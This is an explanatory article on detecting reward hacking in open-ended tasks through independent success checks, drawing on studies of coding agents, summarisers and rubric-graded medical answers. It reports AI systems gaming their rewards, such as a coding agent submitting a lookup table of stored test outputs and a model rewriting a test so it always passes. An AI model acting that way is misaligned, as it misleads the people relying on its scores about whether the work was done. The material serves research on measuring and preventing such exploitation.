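# Independent success checks for detecting reward exploitation in open-ended tasks

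## Proxy reward, independent success and the lack of a pass/fail test

An AI system is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing its task better. This can happen because the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designers want. For example, developers want a coding system to write working software but reward it for passing tests, and they want a chatbot to give useful answers but reward it for answers that raters like. A system exploits a proxy reward when it raises its score by taking advantage of flaws in the proxy.

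One way to catch reward exploitation is to measure success again with an independent check, one that was not used to train or select the system and that relies on evidence the system could not influence. A high proxy reward with a poor result on this check is a warning sign. Such checks are fairly easy to make for computer programs but much harder for summaries, advice or negotiations, because nobody can write a pass/fail test for those tasks.

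### A program and its hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs on their own) on 30 programming jobs, from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. Each job has a written specification, a set of visible tests that the agent can use while it works, and a set of hidden tests. For a database, the visible tests exercise one feature at a time, such as joining two tables or grouping results, while the hidden tests combine those features in a single query, as a real user would. The hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both sets. An agent that has built what the specification describes should therefore do about equally well on both, and the gap, the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, should be close to zero.

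High scores on the visible tests often did not carry over to the hidden ones. In one of the most severe cases, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure that ran the agent selected for high visible scores, so it dropped the genuine compiler and kept the table.

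Anyone who saw only the visible scores would have made the same choice. A finite set of hidden tests cannot certify a program for every use, and a gap between visible and hidden scores can also come from ordinary mistakes. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, even though it used no trick to pass them. Still, each hidden test gives an unambiguous pass or fail result.

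### Tasks without a test

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. No hidden test could settle that question. Lambert contrasts it with asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer.

A summary of a medical report is less a matter of taste, but it also lacks a pass/fail test. It can be accurate but leave too much out, or cover everything but be too long to read. If it omits one finding out of six, it has neither passed nor failed. A surgeon and the patient's daughter need different summaries of the same report, so a summary's quality depends on who receives it. Lambert points out that a person's preferences also drift with experience, and that raters' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row.

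Success in negotiation can be measured in several ways. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which describes a large competition between AI negotiators, covers the value an agent claimed for itself, the value the two sides created together, the share of talks that ended in a deal, and how the counterpart felt about it. A hard bargainer might claim more in each deal but close fewer deals, so which agent did better depends on what its client wanted. Advice can also take a long time to evaluate. Whether somebody was right to take a job or refinance a loan may only become clear a year later, long after the training run has ended.

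A developer can always get a yes-or-no result from such tasks by setting a threshold, such as eight points out of ten, but whoever awards the points must still judge how good the work is.

### How a judgement becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert's example is a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and over many attempts it learns a rule, called its policy, that earns more points. When the learner is a language model, the policy is the model itself, which turns a prompt into an answer. The training procedure samples answers, scores each one as a whole, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. They commonly add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy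 moves away from its starting point, because optimizing too far against an imperfect score tends to make the policy worse.

A program can score an answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with a known solution. Without a known solution, the score has to come from a person's judgement or a model of it. In the older method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its prediction becomes the reward. Lambert notes that the preferred answer need not be correct, since people only have to prefer it to the alternative. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to grade answers directly. A person or model that scores outputs is a judge, and a judge whose scores supply the reward is the training judge (many papers call it a verifier).

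Judges often work from a rubric, an explicit list of criteria. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish "analytic" rubrics, which score each of several dimensions, from "atomic" ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest reward built on yes-or-no criteria, in which the judge scores each criterion 1 or 0 and the reward is the average. Other designs weight the criteria by importance.

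Lambert reprints a rubric that shows the weakness of using equally weighted criteria as a reward. The prompt is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. The rubric has ten criteria, including that the answer list exactly five artifacts, take each from a different culture, create a sense of intrigue and use engaging language. Accuracy appears in only one criterion, which also covers clarity and good organisation. An answer with five invented artifacts might therefore lose a tenth of its reward, and only if the judge noticed that they were invented.

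Rubrics let developers train on tasks where correctness is not binary, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add that rubric judges are often imprecise and also stationary. Because the standard stays fixed during training, the policy has time to learn the judge's quirks.

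### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J₂(π) for its average true reward, meaning the reward that captures what the designers want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

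A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a reward of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower with the owner.

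Safe proxies of this sort are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are considered, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. Almost any useful proxy for a good summary is therefore hackable. But the definition covers all possible policies, and a particular training run may never reach the ones where hacking occurs. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments with hand-built proxies in which optimisation led to hacking in five of nine settings.

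*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive and argues for a threshold on the true reward, below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting rule. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. This rule is closer to what a developer worries about, since it compares the trained model with the one they already had. However, it misses cases where a policy improves slightly on the true reward but collects much more proxy reward through a fault.

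Applying either definition still requires measurement, because both refer to the true reward, which nobody has in open-ended tasks. An independent check estimates that reward.

### Reading the two scores together

The proxy reward and the checked result for the same outputs can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. "High" and "low" are relative to a baseline, usually the policy before training.

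| | High checked success | Low checked success |
|---|---|---|
| **High proxy reward** | The policy probably does the task well, unless the check has the same blind spot as the proxy | Exploitation is a leading suspect; a weak judge, an ordinary mistake or a faulty check could also explain it |
| **Low proxy reward** | The proxy misses good work, or the check is too lenient | The policy probably cannot do the task, though it may have tried to exploit the proxy and failed |

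Each combination of proxy reward and independent success has exceptions to its usual interpretation. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports several from coding agents that had the opportunity to cheat and were then checked with hidden tests. In three cases, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, submitted a heuristic that passed both the visible and hidden tests without solving the problem in general. Some problems had several valid answers but a grader that accepted only one, so a correct program could score badly. In a few runs, Claude Code copied some test answers into its program and still failed the visible tests.

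The top right cell needs the most care. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests a task called for, but put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. The grader passed the agent anyway. The pass was undeserved, but the evidence pointed to a mismatch between the task and the grader rather than an attempted bypass. This distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a score can be trusted. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise judges cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent. But someone who wants to repair the training needs to know what caused the undeserved pass.

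A gap between the proxy score and the independent score at a single checkpoint is also weak evidence of reward exploitation, because it may have existed before training began. For example, a lenient judge might give a set of summaries 85 out of 100 while a strict panel gives them 60, simply because their standards differ. If a developer scores a series of checkpoints both ways, a constant difference in strictness doesn't affect whether the two scores move together. Skalse and colleagues sketch the bad pattern, in which both rewards rise at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

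Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment to study this. The model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes its answer in one file, which a second file tests, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic solves the original puzzle. They count an output as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Of the eight models they trained directly on the proxy, two learned to cheat. They then had the models that had not learned to cheat imitate about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. After that, reinforcement learning led one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to cheat on about 96% of problems, mostly by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The proxy reward rose while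 the true reward fell, which is much harder to explain by a strict grader.

### What makes a check independent

Khalifa and colleagues could compute the true reward exactly. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which uses the same environment, calls its equivalent the gold reward, a common name for the score researchers treat as the truth in an experiment. In open-ended work, the gold reward is often only a score from another model, and how much to trust it depends on how independent it is. Independence has four parts, and a check can have some without the others.

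An independent success check should rest on different evidence from the proxy reward. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* combined features that the visible tests had exercised separately, so a table of stored answers could not pass them. Gabor and colleagues set aside a random 30% of each problem's existing tests, up to ten, so a rule of thumb that passed the visible tests could pass the hidden ones too. They found that hidden tests caught little that a language-model judge had missed. For a summary, different evidence might mean facts from the source that the training judge never saw. A check that reads only the finished text can be misled by the same features that made the text persuasive.

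It should also make different errors, which is a separate matter, because two judges can look at different material and share a weakness for confident prose. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges overlap. He had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by how one bears on the other, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

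k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli found r = 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine were wrong together, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judge set-ups labelling shop products and got about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between set-ups from the same model family and at 0.34 across families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt does. This is the reason to draw a reference panel, a group of judges kept only for checking, from different families or professions. It is also a reason not to take a unanimous panel as proof.

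The third requirement is that the check stay out of training, even indirectly. Khalifa and colleagues withheld the true reward from the training signal and used it only for monitoring. They had filtered their worked examples by the proxy reward, which let in examples that cheated. Filtering by the true reward would have removed those examples, but the true reward would then have helped shape the policy, and an independent measurement would have required a different check.

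Choosing a checkpoint is the use of a success check that people most easily forget. The search that selected the lookup table over the real compiler involved no training, only repeated selection by visible score. Pressure from a user can have a similar effect. In *Chasing the Public Score*, people kept asking coding agents to improve a published score, and within ten rounds both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were exploiting the answer labels. A developer who scores fifty checkpoints with an expert panel and releases the highest-scoring one has selected partly for quality and partly for the panel's errors. The winning score will tend to be too high, even if no checkpoint trained on the panel's marks. The developer can still use the panel to choose, but then needs fresh outputs and different judges to measure the chosen checkpoint's quality.

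## Summaries scored by a model of human preference

An early experiment in summarisation deliberately trained a language model too far and measured how it exploited its reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and many asked for advice. Each summary had to convey the post to someone who would never read it, in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 35 words.

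### People's choices as the reward

The OpenAI team hired labellers who read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The team collected 64,832 comparisons and trained a reward model to predict the choices. The model scores each summary, and the difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a labeller would prefer the first summary. A summary that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of the time.

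Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summariser to earn higher scores. For a post x and a summary y, the reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model would have written y before reinforcement learning began. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. The average of that logarithm, over the summaries the policy actually writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from its starting point, which is zero when the two models are identical.

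The method worked at moderate strength. Labellers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length reduced it by only about five percentage points. The two final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Spread evenly over 48 tokens, 18 nats means that the policy was about one and a half times as likely as its starting point to choose each token it wrote.

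### Pushing past the peak

To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of theirs, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference for the policies' summaries fell below what the reward model predicted. Under the strongest optimisation, the model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' choices, so higher scores tended to go with worse summaries.

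The bad summaries that Stiennon and colleagues printed came from a policy at about 250 nats, or a factor of roughly 180 per token. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a profane plea for help. The policy used almost the same words for posts about a broken fridge and a flatmate who was pocketing rent. Somebody "stubbornly" does something, often despite a "reasonable compromise offer", this is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the text closes with "pls halp" or a variant. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the summaries still kept the rough gist of the posts, but some did not. Where the human-written summary describes a girlfriend who covers her tracks online, the policy's version has her snooping.

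Another of their tests suggests where the pleas for help came from. They took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model of the same size as the one in the experiment scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. Because so many of the training posts did ask for advice, a closing question had probably been a fair sign of a good summary before a policy began adding one to every summary.

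The labellers who ran this check came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained the reward model, so the check could expose the reward model's errors but not the labellers' own. Two labellers agreed 71% of the time when both summaries came from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate people. Agreement fell to 60% when both came from the reinforcement-learning policy of that size, where chance would give 50%. Small differences in quality are hard to judge, so human comparison is much better at catching a collapse, such as summaries containing "pls halp", than at catching its first signs.

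### A larger model in place of people

Accurately plotting quality against optimisation takes far more human comparisons than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took their gold reward from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of from people. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, a broader task than summarising. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels and serve as proxies. This let them measure a policy's gold reward at every point as its proxy reward rose.

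They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, needs no training: the policy writes n answers and the proxy reward model picks the one it scores highest. This also moves the outputs away from the starting point, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting score set to zero, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

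- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a describes how quickly the outputs really improve at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that improvement. Both can vary with the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for some best-of-n set-up (values invented for illustration).

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold reward |
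|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.6 |

The gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, which is 2 in this case. Picking the best of 22,000 answers gives no higher a gold reward than picking the best of six, although the winner's proxy reward is much higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully on a run that went up to 60,000.

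The curve for reinforcement learning bends down more gently, because log d grows slowly, and peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula probably fails near that point. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so d can't be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimized. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold reward a policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was barely better than chance. The KL penalty improved the gold reward no more than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

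They also worked out what would happen if the proxy were simply noisy. Let the proxy reward be the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Among outputs whose proxy reward is some amount above average, the true reward is above average by only a fraction of that amount:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the proxy's noise has the same variance as the true reward, half of every apparent gain is real. The gap between the proxy and the true reward widens as optimisation goes on, but the true reward never falls. This kind of noise alone can therefore explain a widening gap, but not a peak followed by a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy producing answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, so that features that used to indicate quality no longer do.

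### What a gold model cannot show

One of their examples shows the limits of the method. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and the proxy reward rose to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34, which is ordinary overoptimisation. But the best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than that of the right answer.

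In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model defines which answer is better. They acknowledge that their set-up measures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, but not the mismatch between people's labels and what people actually want. If labellers tend to choose answers that only look right, a gold model trained on their choices will probably favour such answers too, and a policy that exploits this weakness will appear to be improving. The gold model and the proxies were also built from the same family of language models, so some of their errors probably coincide. The curves are good evidence that optimising against an imperfect copy of a standard eventually lowers performance on that standard, but they don't measure how good the standard is.

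Later work with gold models has the same limit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data from different random starts and used the lowest of the five scores as the reward. This removed the decline in best-of-n sampling and, with a small KL penalty, in reinforcement learning. Averaging the five scores was not enough when the labels were noisy. Taking the minimum protects against errors that only some of the reward models make, but an error that all five share with the gold model will not show up in either the reward or the check.

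Another remedy is to keep collecting preferences as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the new kinds of output. Stiennon and colleagues did a version of this by adding comparisons of summaries from policies trained against one reward model to the training data for the next. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if a and b stay the same, splitting a distance d into k rounds should add b d log k to the final gold reward. Since log k grows more slowly as k increases, going from one round to two should help more than twice as much as going from three to four.

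Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a gold model labelled the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model was trained on those labels. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setup tested. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from overoptimisation.

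Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, not just their averages. They found that the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round. The averages partly hid this, so a developer who plots only mean scores could miss it.

In this experiment, the gold model that scored the policies also labelled every new batch of comparisons, so part of the improvement may come from the reward model learning the gold model's peculiarities.

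### Checking a summary against its source

A developer can check a summary against its source document without asking anyone which version they prefer. The developer can test whether the source supports each claim, whether the summary covers the important points, and whether a reader who has only the summary can answer questions about the source.

Comparing a summary with its source is safer than comparing it with an existing human-written summary, as older metrics do. ROUGE, the best known of these metrics, counts the words that two summaries share. Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched labellers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had imitated people, and about 50% on summaries from their reinforcement-learning model. Human-written summaries can also be poor. The researchers looked at 20 cases from a standard collection of news articles where labellers had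 strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its official summary. Thirteen of the official summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article.

Support is the most concrete of the three. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) lists yes-or-no questions a judge can ask about a summary, in effect a small rubric. Does it present a possibility as a definite fact? Does it link two events as cause and effect when the source does not? Does it say something has happened when the source says it is only planned? A fluent summary can still make all of these errors.

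*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores support and coverage by having a language model write and answer questions. For support, the model writes 4 to 10 questions and answers from the summary, then answers the same questions from the source. Each pair of answers gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, scores of 0.6 or below count as zero, and the support score is the average. For coverage, the model writes 6 to 12 questions about the key information in the source and tries to answer them from the summary alone, replying "unanswerable" if the summary does not contain enough information. The coverage score is the share of questions it can answer.

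The coverage score is already a kind of reader test, with a language model as the reader, but it counts a question as covered if the summary provides any answer, even a wrong one. A proper reader check should also compare the reader's answers with the source. Stiennon and colleagues had their labellers do something similar by hand, writing down what they took a summary to mean before they saw the post. This revealed ambiguities that people miss when they have already read the post.

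The checks have to be used together. Suppose a landlord's notice makes five points: the water will be off on Tuesday, it will be off from 9 to 3, tenants should store some on Monday night, the heating will be off until the evening, and everyone should run the taps for five minutes before drinking. One summary reads, in full, "The water will be off on Tuesday." The notice supports its only claim, so it scores 100% for support, but it covers one point out of five. A second summary correctly gives the day, the hours and the advice about storing water, but gives the time for running the taps as ten minutes. Three of its four claims are supported, so it scores 75%.

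If support alone were the reward, the nearly empty summary would score highest, and training would push the policy towards saying as little as possible. A tenant who relied on that summary would have no water stored and would not know when the supply was coming back. The second summary scores four out of five on coverage, but only three on a reader test that marks the answers, because "ten minutes" is wrong.

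Real ratings also show that a summary can score high on accuracy while leaving out much of the post. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers score summaries out of seven, and one of the summaries was the post's own title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?" It got 7 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 2 overall. A coverage score needs a length limit, because copying out the whole source would earn full marks. Preference scores do not reliably provide that limit. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the new version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges.

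### How well the checks agree with people

Language models do most of this checking, and their agreement with experts depends heavily on what they judge. Two papers measured agreement on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles with expert ratings. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how closely the experts agree with one another, and *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the expert scores with those of two language models on all 1,600 summaries. Both used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative when judges tend to disagree.

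| What the judge rates | Experts with one another | Gemma-3 with experts | Qwen-3.5 with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source (support) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Relevance (close to coverage) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Fluency | 0.59 | −0.38 | −0.19 |

Experts largely agree on whether a summary is true to its source, and the models partly agree with them. The best model in *Rating Roulette* reached 0.73 on this criterion, still below the usual threshold for replacing human judges. Experts agree much less about what is important enough to include, so the highest agreement any automatic check of coverage could reach is also lower. The fluency row is a concern because broken English was the most obvious fault of the overoptimised Reddit summaries, and a developer could not count on either model to rate fluency as an expert would.

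Asking a model judge narrower questions seems to help. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge based on GPT-4o and a group of human annotators answered three yes-or-no questions on 522 customer-support cases: whether the summary covered the customer's issue, whether it recorded what the support agent had promised, and whether it was true to the conversation. The model matched an expert auditor's labels better than the annotators did on almost every metric. The people who wrote the questions knew what a support agent needs from a summary. In a study of video summaries, *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), a model's coverage scores agreed well with the average of three undergraduates' scores, with a correlation of 0.71. The undergraduates, who were not experts,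 correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.78.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their question method on seven collections and report Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the stronger of their two models, tau for coverage was 0.74 on patents, 0.50 on SummEval and 0.26, the lowest, on Reddit posts. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.26 means the method and the human raters ordered about 63% of pairs the same way. The Reddit summaries came from eight models trained by reinforcement learning, so of the seven collections they most closely match what a developer would need to check for exploitation. Support was harder to measure on long government reports, where the correlation with experts ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 depending on how the method compared answers. A developer can correct an average score for a judge's known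 error rate, but these figures suggest measuring that rate again for each new kind of document.

None of these collections recorded whether a summary was useful to a particular person. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, recruited 20 people, including researchers, nurses and students, who typed in questions from their own work and chose between summaries of the research papers retrieved. Over 420 comparisons, no automatic metric or language-model judge did much better than chance at predicting the choices, with alphas from −0.18 to 0.17. Even judges that had a description of the reader did badly. The readers preferred the same model in 73% of first-round comparisons between summaries from two different models, so they were not choosing at random.

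Cachola and colleagues also altered summaries in ways that should move a score in a known direction. When they appended unrelated sentences from other papers, one judge's rating for informativeness went up. Lengthening a summary without adding information also shifted most of the scores. The judges were Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Prometheus-7B. Neither was a leading model by 2026, and a stronger one might do better. Evaluators can easily run the same tests on any judge before relying on it.

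A check that passes those tests can still become less reliable if summaries are optimized for it. Nguyen and colleagues gave the unanswered questions back to a language model and had it revise its summaries. For patent summaries that had started with poor coverage, the average coverage score rose from 0.43 to 0.79. For scientific papers, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.59, and support fell from 0.78 to 0.73. They scored the revised summaries with the same question method that had guided the revisions, so the coverage score had become a proxy reward and was no longer an independent check.

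## Medical and science answers graded against rubrics

A patient's question about check-ups after a stent operation has no single correct answer, but a doctor can list what a good reply should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such a list, or rubric, for each question to reward models during training in medicine and science. Their best version beat training with a judge that simply rated each answer on a scale, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

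Some of the reward gained in such training may come from exploitation. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models against rubrics, then had a reference panel of three stronger models mark the results. The panel first marked with the rubric, which revealed errors by the training judge, and then without it, which revealed a fault in the rubrics that even a flawless judge would not have fixed.

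### The score and the judges

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight w, which is positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a fault. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = [Σ₊ w g + Σ₋ |w| (1 − g)] / Σ |w|,

where Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ covers those with negative weights, and the sum underneath covers them all. An answer earns credit by including what it should and by avoiding faults. All the weights in this experiment were positive, which reduces the reward to the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge credits the first and the last. The reward is 0.7. If the judge credited the last one by mistake, the answer deserved only 0.5.

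The policy in the main runs was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. It trained on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated criteria. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the 16.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran this training twice in each field, once with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Developers often use weak judges because a judge has to grade every answer at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained against GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger model they used for checking cost 20 times as much.

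The panel, which played no part in training, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different developer. Its members received the same answers, rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any difference between the two scores comes from the difference in judges. The shared inputs also limit the panel's independence. Its members may make different errors from the training judge, but they see no additional evidence, and as long as they follow the rubric they cannot reveal its flaws.

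### Counting the credits that the panel rejects

When the proxy reward rises, the policy may be improving, exploiting the judge, or both. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. Every 25 training steps, they had it answer the same 300 test prompts in each field. A criterion is a new credit if the training judge marks it as met at this checkpoint but did not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that all three panel members reject:

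exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N,

where N is 1 for a new credit and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion and 0 otherwise.

In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of new credits, counted by weight, at the first measurement and 65% late in training. Credits that split the panel do not count as rejected, so the panel unanimously supported at most 61% of the early credits and 35% of the late ones.

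| Field | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

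The weak judge wrongly credited about one in ten criteria on the untrained model's medical answers, which gave little sign of what would happen during training. The later figure of 65% is higher partly because it is a share of new credits rather than of all criteria. But training also favours answers that the judge overrates, which makes its errors more common.

With the weak judge, the panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept climbing. In science, the panel's score rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and stayed close to that. Both policies still ended with higher rubric scores than they started with, so this was milder than the collapse of the Reddit summariser. With the strong judge, the panel's score and the training judge's score rose together.

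The way the exploitation rate counts new credits could inflate the late figures. A criterion that loses its credit at one checkpoint and regains it at the next counts as new again. Once a policy has stopped improving, many of its "new" credits may be borderline cases that the judge grades inconsistently. But this inconsistency would probably affect the strong judge's runs too, and their rates did not climb.

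Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. They repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both reached higher panel scores than the smaller policy, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### How the judges go wrong

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. The weak judge gave about seven times as many of these as the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the mistake behind each credit in one sentence, leaving out the medical or scientific content, and then sorted the descriptions into three groups.

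One criterion from the rubrics can illustrate all three. It requires an answer to include the fact that plasma volume grows more than red blood cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers below are invented.

- The judge accepts part of a compound requirement (36.0% of cases). The answer says that plasma grows more than red cells but never mentions dilution.
- The judge treats something implied as if the answer had stated it (34.6%). The answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge assumes the explanation.
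- The judge matches too loosely (29.4%). The answer says that the heart pumps more blood in pregnancy, and the judge accepts this related fact in place of the required one.

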